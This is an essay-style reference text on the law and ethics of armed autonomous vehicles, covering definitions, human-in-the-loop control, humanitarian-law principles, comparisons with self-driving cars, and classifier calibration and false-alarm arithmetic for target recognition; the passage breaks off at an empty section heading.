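# The ethics of armed autonomous vehicles and the limits of autonomous force

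## What an armed autonomous vehicle is and which rules govern attacks in war

An armed autonomous vehicle is an uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel that moves by itself and can, in at least one of its modes, find, select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. It is one kind of autonomous weapon system, a category that also includes stationary weapons such as border sentry guns and landmines. Armed forces have used autonomous weapon systems for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles or to guard a fixed place. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries are loosening the limits on where such weapons go and what they attack, while adding artificial intelligence and the ability to fly in swarms.

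### From a sensor reading to an attack

Before launch, a person chooses a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the system will treat as a target, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a particular radar. Once the person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, sound, weight or radio emissions. Software or a simple mechanism compares the readings with the profile, and a close enough match triggers the attack. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The profile of a simple mine, for example, is a weight on a pressure plate. The ICRC points out that the person who activated the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set it off, or exactly when and where.

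Aurel Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that "selecting a target" can refer to two different acts. An operator picks a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and the machine finds a member of it. In NATO practice, selection starts much earlier. Political leaders decide which kinds of target may be considered, staff nominate candidates and check whether attacking them would be lawful, and the crew confirms before firing that the object in front of them is the one on the list. Sari expects autonomous weapons, for the foreseeable future, to take over only some of the work near the end, chiefly matching a candidate against a profile, which is the step that applies a general plan to a particular vehicle.

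Software can also do the earlier work, as in Project Maven, a US programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Lawyers generally do not count such a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon, because a person formally decides whether to accept its proposals.

An aircraft may take off, follow a route, avoid obstacles and land without a pilot, and still release a weapon only on a person's command. The ICRC's definition therefore covers autonomy in the critical functions of identifying, selecting and attacking a target, and leaves out self-navigation and "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen. The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood, in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), prefer to speak of autonomous functions rather than autonomous vehicles. They worry much less about software that keeps tracking a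 target a person has identified than about software that finds the target. They also describe a missile-armed drone on a reconnaissance flight whose overseers switch it to strike mode in the air. The switch does not change the airframe, so a definition has to consider modes.

Suppose that a commander sends a drone to search a 5 km by 5 km box for enemy air-defence vehicles, the trucks and tracked carriers that hold radars and anti-aircraft missiles. The box contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are air-defence vehicles. To keep the case simple, the other 980 are civilian cars, lorries and buses. A weapon that struck vehicles at random would hit a civilian vehicle 98 times in 100. Only the target profile, the sensors, the limits on the search or a person watching can lower that figure. The person may lose contact with the drone, because the enemy can jam its radio link.

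### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when each attack needs that person's approval. For example, a drone sends back a picture, and the operator approves or rejects the attack. A person is on the loop when the machine attacks by itself but the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop when nobody approves or stops the machine's attacks after launch.

Usage of these terms varies. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous and gives as an example a rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has picked. On the definitions above, that person is in the loop. The entry also discusses a harder case, a sentry gun that fires on anything moving inside an area but that a commander can switch off. According to the entry, the switch does not put the commander on the loop, because the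 gun still selects and engages targets by itself. It adds that people may be able to control the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence, but cannot monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. The labels describe a person's place in the process but not how much the person can do from there, so a person with half a second to veto an attack gets the same label as one with a minute.

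Jamming can change which label applies to a drone in mid-flight. When the link fails, the drone might fly home, continue only against a vehicle the operator had already marked, or go on searching and attack whatever matches its profile. A drone built to go on searching is an autonomous weapon system, even if an operator approves every attack while the radio works. By jamming the link, the enemy chooses when the operator goes from in the loop to out of it.

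### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". This expressly includes weapons that operators supervise and can override. The directive classifies weapons separately, as semi-autonomous, if they are meant to engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November, still quote the 2023 wording.

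The ICRC's definition also uses the verbs "select" and "engage", but adds that information from the environment triggers the force, on the basis of a generalised target profile. The two definitions cover nearly the same weapons, but the ICRC's wording makes it clearer that the reason for concern is that the user commits to an attack before knowing what the weapon will strike.

The third text is a report from the Group of Governmental Experts, where states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discuss the subject. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and it also sets out prohibitions and controls. Paragraph 25 covers only *lethal* systems, and describes such a system as a combination of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with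 loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operator.

A draft definition discussed in 2025 had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of that week's meeting. By December the group's *Rolling text* (2025) included it. Because "and" joins the functions, each added function is one more thing the machine must do before the definition applies. If analysts identify an air-defence vehicle on a satellite photograph and the drone then selects and strikes it, a government could argue that a human did the identifying. Sari thinks this dispute over connecting words has the wrong focus, because people contribute to identification and selection in every autonomous weapon, if only by setting the target profile. He would base the definition on how the operator and the system divide the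 work.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, Sari raises two further doubts about the final wording. One concerns the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required functional integration, which he reads as covering only components that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon system. The chair of the group maintained that the new phrase means the same and merely avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari is not convinced, because in a network of sensors and weapons, one node may spot a target, another confirm it and a third fire, and the nodes may swap roles from one attack to the next. Under the new phrase, it may be impossible to tell in advance which combination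 of nodes is the weapon system.

Sari also questions the phrase "capable of", which, read literally, might cover a sensor that has never contributed to an attack, simply because it could. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, so they might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon. Sari says the drafters may not have intended this consequence, but he does not call it a flaw. CSIS, a Washington think tank, deliberately recommends something similar, that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. For the drone over the box, the outcome of this dispute determines whether a second, unarmed drone that sends it a radar's position is part of the weapon.

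Lundgren and Wood argue against looking for one correct definition, because a definition of a man-made thing is a tool whose quality depends on its purpose. They consider the US and ICRC wording, which they call the "standard view", too broad for most purposes. Taken literally, it covers combat dogs, human soldiers, and a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. It also leaves a weapon unregulated while it is broken, since a broken weapon cannot select anything. They find paragraph 25 too broad as well, because a system that fires only at objects can still kill, for example when debris lands on a town.

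Stricter definitions have other problems. In a 2017 doctrine paper, Britain reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that this definition settles the legal question in advance, because a weapon able to rewrite itself after testing could never pass legal review. The objection is somewhat unfair, because Taddeo and Blanchard do not require that a weapon be able to rewrite its rules.

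Lundgren and Wood's own proposal starts by defining autonomous weapons as machine-based weapon systems that, if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add the details their purpose requires, such as which functions are autonomous, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the weapon moves or flies in a swarm. The drone in the example becomes a mobile weapon against objects that finds, selects and engages targets autonomously once its link fails. This description is far more useful to a commander or a lawyer than the basic definition alone, which also fits a mine. The proposal looks weaker as a basis for a treaty, because governments could choose details that exclude their own arsenals. Lundgren and Wood's remedy is for the parties to be honest about their aims, which is a lot to expect in a negotiation.

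### Weapons that already fit, and weapons that may

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the weapon does by itself | Person's place | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Explodes on pressure, contact or proximity | Out of the loop | Documented |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun | When to switch it to automatic | Searches, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result | On the loop, with very little time | Documented |
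| Harpy loitering munition | Search area and type of radar signal | Circles, then dives on a radar that transmits | Out of the loop | Documented |
| Lock-on attack drone, Ukraine | Which vehicle to hit | Follows and strikes it after the link fails | In the loop for the choice, then absent | Documented |
| Attack drone that finds its own targets, Libya and Ukraine | Area and profile | Selects and strikes | Out of the loop | Alleged |

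Sari records that Phalanx entered service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted it. It carries out the whole engagement, from searching for targets to confirming the kill, without operator input. Its usual targets are missiles and aircraft closing on a warship, which are hard to confuse with anything civilian. The ICRC's examples also include active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a tank, and some loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find a target to dive into. According to the ICRC, most systems now in use operate where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can step in. Mines are the exception, and their effects have been bad enough that many states have banned anti-personnel mines.

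Harpy is the weapon most similar to the drone in the example. It moves, searches an area, and attacks air-defence radars without an operator approving each attack. Its target profile is a radar transmission, which no bus emits, but it can't find a radar whose crew has switched off the transmitter. A drone that recognises air-defence vehicles by their shape can still find them when they aren't transmitting, but it has to distinguish them from lorries.

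The war in Ukraine has made another design common. A pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed, and if jamming then cuts the link, software on the drone tracks the vehicle and steers into it. This is not an autonomous weapon system by the ICRC's definition, because a person chose the target, and the US directive classes it as semi-autonomous. But once the link is cut, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks up during the last few hundred metres. The loop terms do not describe these drones well because they do not distinguish between choosing a target and being able to stop the attack.

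There is much less evidence that drones have chosen their own targets in battle. A UN panel of experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that retreating forces had been attacked with weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any particular strike took place in that mode. Similar reports from Ukraine are hard for outsiders to check, because a video of a hit does not show whether a pilot had marked the target first. The ICRC says autonomous weapons are currently used against objects, and it wants a ban on those that target people before anyone develops them.

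### The rules for attacks

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight once a war has begun, imposes duties on people. Commanders and soldiers must decide whether an attack is lawful, and they are accountable for that decision even when a machine carries out the attack.

**Distinction** allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. A gunner may fire at a tank but not at the school bus behind it. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hotel that houses troops qualifies by use, but only while the troops stay. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental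 Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers but returned to civilian service before the strike. The 20 air-defence vehicles in the box are an easier case because they are military objectives by nature, so their status is unlikely to change between launch and attack.

There is disagreement about how far the principle of distinction restricts autonomous weapons. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts that the principle limits when, where and how commanders may use them, but argues that it cannot justify a blanket ban on any existing or near-future autonomous weapon.

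A fighter who is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness, is protected from attack. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands stops being a lawful target at that moment. The law does not specify a single gesture of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. The ICRC doubts that sensors could reliably distinguish a soldier laying down a weapon from one about to shoulder it. The problem arises even with drones that target vehicles, because a second drone may arrive while a wounded crew lies beside the vehicle the first one has just hit.

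**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying a radar vehicle may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a crowded clinic. The test is based on what a commander could reasonably foresee, including indirect harm such as the effects of a power cut. There is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. When launching the drone, the commander does not know where in the 25 square kilometres it will strike or who will be there.

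**Precautions** are the duties to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A pilot who sees a red cross on what the briefing called a missile launcher must call off the attack. The ICRC and Sari disagree about when the user of an autonomous weapon must verify targets. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so the commander must assess in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. Sari argues that the duty applies to the actual object under attack and cannot be fully met until a person or the machine identifies that object, which happens after launch. If he is right, the machine, or a person who still has a link to it, must do part of the checking. The proportionality assessment must also come after launch, since nobody can weigh the harm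 of striking a target before knowing what it is.

**Liability to attack** is a concept from the ethics of war, not its law. A person is liable if they have lost the right not to be attacked, usually through what they do or threaten to do. A sniper who fires on villagers is liable, but a villager he uses as a shield is not. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), holds that soldiers on both sides lose their immunity by becoming dangerous to each other, whichever side is in the right. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), replies that people do not forfeit their rights by defending themselves or others against a wrongful attack. On his view, the crew of an air-defence vehicle that shields a city from an unjust invasion is not liable, although the law permits the invader to kill them. A drone's target profile contains nothing about the justice of the war, but a human soldier who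 fires at the same vehicle usually has no more information about its crew.

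## What changes when an autonomous vehicle carries a weapon

A self-driving car and an armed autonomous vehicle share much of their software. Both detect objects, predict where those objects will move and plan a path. Comparing the two helps separate the problems of letting a machine act by itself from the problems of arming it.

### Avoiding people and aiming at them

Any harm a self-driving car causes is a side effect of carrying people or goods, and engineers try to reduce it to zero. An armed vehicle does its job by destroying things and, often, by killing the people in or near them. Its designers need a standard that separates the harm it should cause from the harm it shouldn't, and that standard depends on facts about people, such as whether they are soldiers and whether they have surrendered. In *Autonomy Is the New Black*, a paper written at the Canadian Forces College, Parkinson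 (2018) observes that writers on the ethics of self-driving cars start by asking how to program them to act ethically, while writers on autonomous weapons start by asking whether to program them to attack at all.

When a car's software is unsure, the car can usually slow down, pull over and wait. An armed vehicle can hold fire, which protects anyone it might have hit by mistake but may leave others in danger. If a drone does not fire on an air-defence vehicle because the image is unclear, that vehicle may later shoot down a crewed aircraft. Holding fire is still the better default in most cases, because the aircraft can take another route or wait for a second look at the vehicle, while a mistaken strike on a bus cannot be undone. Many people also think it is worse to kill an innocent person than to fail to stop someone else from killing one.

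Most people on a road want vehicles to notice them, so cyclists carry lights and drivers signal before they turn. In war, the enemy hides and sets out decoys. An air-defence crew parked among lorries gains from making its vehicle look like a lorry, and a guerrilla fighter gains from looking like a farmer. Aron Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, grants that war differs from traffic in this way but thinks the difference does not affect the task of telling combatants from civilians, because everyone has an interest in keeping the two apart. That is hard to accept when fighters gain from such disguises. Civilians do want the drone to recognise them, but they don't know its target profile, so a driver can't tell that the pipes on his roof make his lorry resemble a missile launcher. The enemy also searches for the software's mistakes and can reuse any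 pattern that fools it.

### A person running towards the vehicle

Imagine two uncrewed ground vehicles at dusk, one delivering groceries and the other guarding a military checkpoint. Each vehicle's cameras detect a person 30 metres away, running straight at it with something in one hand.

The delivery vehicle brakes, and to do so it needs only the person's position and speed, because braking is right whether the runner is a child chasing a ball or a thief. If the software mistakes a sheet of plastic for a person, the delivery is a little late or, at worst, a car hits the vehicle from behind. If it misses a real person, that person may die, so engineers have good reason to make the vehicle quick to identify objects as people and quick to brake.

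An armed vehicle can decide very little from the runner's position and speed. He may be an attacker with a grenade, a soldier coming over to surrender, or a father with a phone who is fleeing gunfire. If the software mistakes the phone for a grenade, the delivery vehicle brakes as it would have anyway, but the armed vehicle may kill the father. If the software overlooks the runner, the delivery vehicle can run him over, while the armed vehicle does not shoot at him, although it may fail to count him as a bystander when it fires at someone else.

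Dombrovszki points out that developers may use software written for self-driving cars to automate infantry fighting vehicles. A good safety record on the road would be little evidence that the software is suited to combat, because road safety records don't cover errors such as mistaking a phone for a grenade.

The two kinds of death also call for different explanations. If the delivery vehicle hits the father, investigators ask whether it could have stopped. If the armed vehicle shoots him, the people who deployed it must show they had good grounds for letting it treat a man running with an object in his hand as a target. Braking needs no such grounds, so a car can brake on a suspicion too weak to justify shooting.

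### What an empty vehicle may do to protect itself

A human guard who shot the father could say that he had feared for his life. No life is at stake aboard the armed vehicle, so the usual ground of self-defence is missing. *Autonomised Harming*, a 2023 article in *Philosophical Studies*, concludes from a similar contrast that the rules for autonomous weapons must be considerably stricter than those for soldiers. Fear, pressure and lack of information partly excuse many soldiers who kill people they had no right to kill, but a machine cannot be blamed or excused.

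Self-driving cars raise a related problem when they carry passengers. Parkinson describes a survey in which 76 per cent of participants thought that a car should sacrifice its one passenger to spare ten pedestrians, though most would not buy such a car. An empty vehicle has no passenger to favour. Parkinson also cites the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who warns against calculating the comparative worth of lives but accepts simple calculations when a car must choose between life and property. On that view, an empty car should wreck itself rather than hit someone.

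In war, enemy soldiers are lawful targets whether or not they threaten the vehicle, unless they are *hors de combat*. A drone therefore needs no right of self-defence to fire at a soldier who is aiming a missile at it. Such a right would matter for people the drone may not otherwise attack, such as a villager stripping parts from a stranded vehicle, and for nearly everyone in peacetime. The standard for law enforcement is much stricter and does not allow killing someone only to protect the vehicle itself. In written evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, Heyns, Akande and colleagues cite the UN principle that police may intentionally use firearms to kill only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

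One argument for letting an armed autonomous vehicle kill in its own defence is that it protects troops nearby. Military rules of engagement commonly allow soldiers to defend their unit and friendly forces close by, and a vehicle that shields a patrol under fire may be all that keeps the patrol alive. This justification depends on the danger to the soldiers, so it does not cover a vehicle parked in an empty depot or a drone flying alone. Losing a drone does weaken the army and so may eventually endanger troops, but so does losing a fuel lorry or a crate of radios, and few people would accept killing a thief to save a crate of radios.

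Another reply is that the vehicle is valuable military property. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft worth about $176 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States prepared retaliatory strikes and called them off, but in January 2020 it told the UN Security Council that the shooting had been an "armed attack", which gives a state the legal right to use force in self-defence. Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer writing in the Naval Law Review (2021), argues that destroying an uncrewed system can sometimes amount to an armed attack even though nobody could have died, but she finds that other states have not generally endorsed the American position.

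Even if Stamper is right, her argument concerns what a government may do after it has established who attacked and whether force is necessary and proportionate. It does not justify an aircraft killing someone to save itself. States also have other ways to recover property. When China seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, the United States protested and China returned it. The case for defending the vehicle as property is strongest where an enemy might capture it and use its weapon against people, but designers can reduce much of that danger by making the weapon disable itself.

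Suppose armed autonomous drones may fire at anyone who seems to be aiming a shoulder-launched missile at them. Their software raises 20 alarms. In 16 cases an enemy soldier really is aiming a missile, and half of those missiles would hit. The other 4 people are bystanders carrying pipes or camera tripods. If the drones always hold fire, the army loses 16 × ½ = 8 of them. If they always fire first and hit, the army saves those 8 drones but kills all 16 soldiers and 4 bystanders. Some people would defend this policy if each aircraft had a pilot, since it would save 8 pilots. But the drones carry no one, so the policy kills one bystander for every two machines it saves. A commander may still want to attack the 16 soldiers, but must then justify this as an ordinary attack, with the usual duty to verify the target.

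### Handing decisions about rights to algorithms

*Autonomised Harming* asks what could be wrong with letting algorithms decide whom to harm even if they caused less harm than people do. It starts from the usual view that a person's right not to be killed corresponds to other people's duty not to kill them, so violating the right requires breaching the duty. A machine has no duties, because it can't recognise a moral reason or act on one. If a drone kills an innocent person and no human did anything wrong, it seems nobody has violated the victim's rights.

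One response is to call the death bad luck, like death by lightning. The article rejects this because it would make the victim's right irrelevant and weaken any claim to compensation. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that rights can be violated without any moral agency, which would allow a machine to violate them. McMahan objects that falling boulders and charging tigers are not subject to moral constraints and so cannot violate rights. A third proposal is to program the machine to behave as if it had duties. The article objects that the machine would still lack "moral receptiveness", which means noticing moral considerations, reasoning about them in unfamiliar situations and caring about getting the answer right.

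The article then argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. It compares this to appointing a criminal judge, since nobody would knowingly choose a psychopath, however well he knew the law. This is a reason not to let machines decide to harm people, though a large enough reduction in harm might outweigh it.

Many people think that a bomber who destroys a weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, acts less wrongly than one who kills the same number of civilians to spread terror. If the difference lies in the bomber's intentions, it is unclear how the distinction applies to a machine that has none. An act that is wrong for a person might even seem permissible for a machine. The article suggests avoiding this result by focusing on the victims' rights, for example through a rule that the weapon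 must never kill civilians.

The weakest point in the argument is its starting case, a killing that no human wrongdoing explains. The person who launches a drone has duties to the people below, and if carelessness about the target profile or the search area led to the killing, that person violated the victim's rights in an ordinary way. If everyone took proper care and the drone still killed a bystander, the case resembles a freak gust carrying an artillery shell into a house, and it raises questions about accidents as much as about algorithms.

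The argument about moral judgement is stronger, but it applies more to some tasks than to others. The article contrasts criminal sentencing, where people have an interest in a human making the decision, with sorting recycling, where they have none. Recognising a radar signal is closer to sorting recycling, while deciding whether a running man wants to surrender, or whether destroying a radar is worth killing the people next to it, is much closer to sentencing.

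### The charge of a double standard

Many people look forward to self-driving cars but abhor autonomous weapons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, warn that any argument against the weapons may also be an argument against the cars. Dombrovszki builds on this warning to make a charge of bias, and argues that nearly every standard objection applies to both technologies.

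Hackers can take over self-driving cars, and the cars can malfunction and kill people. In a city, they must understand a police officer's hand signals and cope with drivers who break the rules. Dombrovszki thinks this is no easier than telling soldiers from civilians. It may be as hard to say who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone as when an autonomous weapon does, yet philosophers treat this as a problem to solve for cars and as a reason to ban autonomous weapons.

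Purves and colleagues look for an objection that applies only to weapons. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but doesn't regard the suffering he causes as a reason against doing anything. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and an autonomous weapon resembles him because it cannot act for moral reasons either. Purves and colleagues offer two grounds for exempting cars: cars exist for peaceful purposes, and they rarely face life-and-death choices. They do not think the objection is always decisive. It counts against a smart landmine that picks its victims but not against a simple one, yet they accept that the smart mine might still be better overall if it spared civilians.

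Dombrovszki answers that soldiers are legitimate targets, so only mistaken killings of non-combatants should count when comparing how often cars and weapons make lethal choices. As for purpose, a country fighting a just war may use weapons, and it may be enough that the commander has the right intention. The point about commanders has some force, since we don't require a missile to have good intentions. The point about frequency is weaker, because a car may drive for years without having to choose whom to hit, while the drone must decide about each of the 1,000 vehicles it examines. Every one of those decisions could be lethal, including the ones it gets right.

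The charge succeeds against anyone who rejects autonomous weapons merely because software can fail or because responsibility is hard to trace, though even there the circumstances differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* reports scholar Peter Asaro's concern that states will blame a malfunction instead of answering for a military intervention. A car maker can also blame a malfunction, but the victim's family can usually sue the company.

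Several objections to autonomous weapons still hold after a comparison with autonomous cars. One is that cheap, crewless weapons make it easier to start wars, a worry that does not arise for cars. Dombrovszki replies that gunpowder and steamships raised the same worry, but this shows at most that it applies to other weapons too. Another objection is that machines cannot reliably tell whom they may attack. A car seldom has to deal with an enemy and can brake without knowing who someone is. This objection depends on error rates, so better software could overcome it for some targets. The objection that machines lack moral judgement still holds for tasks that require it. The claim that killing by machine offends human dignity also concerns weapons in particular, though Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have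 struggled to explain why it matters whether a soldier is killed by a machine or a person.

Arming a vehicle also changes who bears the risk. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends the use of autonomous weapons and holds that the central question is whether they redistribute risk fairly. Self-driving cars put pedestrians at risk, but pedestrians also ride in cars, receive deliveries and gain from safer roads. An armed drone takes risk away from the soldiers who would otherwise have searched the box. If it makes more mistakes than they would, the extra risk falls on the people in the 980 civilian vehicles, who may gain nothing from the attack.

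## Perception and the making of a target

The risk to the people in those 980 civilian vehicles depends mainly on how often the drone's software misidentifies a civilian vehicle as an air-defence vehicle. The error can arise at any stage from sensing to matching the target profile, and engineers can measure how often it happens only in conditions they have tested.

### From the sensor to the match

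A camera records reflected light and gives the most detail, but it needs daylight and clear air. A thermal camera records the heat objects give off, so it works at night and shows which engines have been running, though a recently parked lorry may look as warm as a recently parked missile carrier. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that an aircraft collects along its flight path into an image of the ground, in any weather and at any hour, but the image changes a great deal with the viewing angle. A radio receiver picks up the transmissions of others without sending out any of its own, which is how Harpy finds a radar.

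In the detection step, software then searches the image for vehicles and draws a rectangle around each one. For classification, a neural network scores the contents of each rectangle against every class on a list, such as car, bus, lorry and air-defence vehicle. A neural network is a program whose internal settings engineers fit to labelled examples. Tracking links the rectangles in successive images, so that the drone can follow one vehicle and combine several views of it. If a missile launcher and a lorry pass under a bridge together, the tracker may swap them and give the lorry the label that was correct for the launcher.

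Finally, the software compares the result with the target profile, which might require the class "air-defence vehicle", a score above 0.8 and a position inside the search area. A profile can also include movement. *Warfare* gives the example of Iron Dome, which identifies an object by radar and then uses its direction and speed to judge whether it is a viable target. Direction and speed are strong evidence that an object is a rocket, because hardly any civilian object flies like one. They are much less useful for identifying military vehicles, because a missile carrier on a road moves like any other heavy lorry.

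### What a confidence score measures

The network first produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the raw scores into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to 1, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a vehicle gets raw scores of 4 for air-defence vehicle, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus. The powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 64.7, so the confidence score for "air-defence vehicle" is 54.6 ÷ 64.7, or about 0.84.

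A score of 0.84 for "air-defence vehicle" measures how far that class is ahead of the others on the classifier's list. The calculation does not guarantee an 84 per cent chance that the label is right. The scores always add up to 1, so if a fire engine drives past and the list has no class for fire engines, "air-defence vehicle" may still get 0.84.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match its success rate. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar settings, gives the example of predictions with a score of 0.8 that are correct about 80 per cent of the time. To check this, testers run the classifier on labelled images it has not seen, group the predictions by score and compare each group's average score with its success rate. If 200 vehicles score about 0.9 and the classifier identifies only 150 correctly, the success rate is 75 per cent and the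 gap is 15 points. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each group, is the expected calibration error.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that this measure depends on where testers draw the boundaries between groups and is sensitive to small test sets. Small test sets are common in military work. The Brier score is an alternative that needs no groups, because it averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome. For a yes-or-no label, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the label is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes weigh heavily.

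Engineers can often correct overconfidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax. Dividing by 2 in the example above lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.63. This makes the score a better guide to the success rate, but it does not correct any wrong labels because the order of the classes stays the same.

Engineers choose the divisor using images from familiar conditions, and it may not suit new ones. In an experiment with pictures of digits, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a calibration error of 1.54 per cent on images like those used in training and 16.2 per cent on another collection. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, with realistic changes in conditions such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Calibration under changed conditions improved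 when they started from large pre-trained models or averaged the outputs of several models. It also improved when they added a few unrelated images to the set used for the correction, but gains in new conditions often made calibration worse in familiar ones.

None of those tasks was military. The surest way to recalibrate a classifier for a new place is with labelled images from that place, and these are harder to get in war. To label images for the drone, somebody would already have to know which vehicles behind enemy lines are air-defence vehicles.

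### How many flagged vehicles are real targets

Suppose a drone's classifier scans 20 air-defence vehicles, which are real targets, and 980 civilian vehicles. If it finds 95 per cent of the air-defence vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones, it flags 19 real targets and about 10 civilian vehicles. Roughly one in three flagged vehicles is therefore civilian.

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this classifier as 99 per cent accurate, because it labels about 989 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. But software that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate, since 980 of the vehicles are civilian. The share of flagged vehicles that are real targets matters more to a bus driver than overall accuracy, and it depends on how many of the vehicles are targets.

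| Real targets among 1,000 vehicles | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Targets found | False alarms | Flagged vehicles that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 19 | 1.0 | 95% |

If the enemy moves 18 of the air-defence vehicles away overnight and civilian traffic takes their place, the share falls from 66 to 16 per cent, even though the classifier is as good as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "label shift" for when the mix of classes changes but each class looks the same. Label shift can spoil calibration even if the weather, the sensor and the vehicles themselves do not change. A score that correctly meant 66 per cent on the first day would have to mean 16 per cent on the second. The pictures do not show this change, so the commander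 has to supply an estimate of how many targets remain.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than finding the last few targets. If a classifier found all 20 air-defence vehicles but still flagged 1 per cent of the others, the share of flagged vehicles that were air-defence vehicles would rise only from 66 to 67 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise it to 95 per cent. Engineers can lower the false-alarm rate by requiring a higher score before the classifier flags a vehicle, but it will then miss more targets. If a stricter setting found 16 of the 20 and flagged one civilian vehicle, the share would be about 94 per cent. This arithmetic cannot settle the moral and legal question of how likely a vehicle must be to be a target before the drone fires.

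When a drone looks at the same object twice, its errors usually aren't independent. If pipes on a lorry's roof cause a mistake in the first look, they will probably cause the same mistake two seconds later. If the errors were independent, requiring a flag both times would cut the expected false alarms from 9.8 to about 0.1 and still find 18 targets. A different kind of sensor is a better check. For example, a sensor that detects radar transmissions would pick up none from the pipes, but it would also fail to confirm real targets whose crews have switched their radars off.

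### New places, weather and viewing angles

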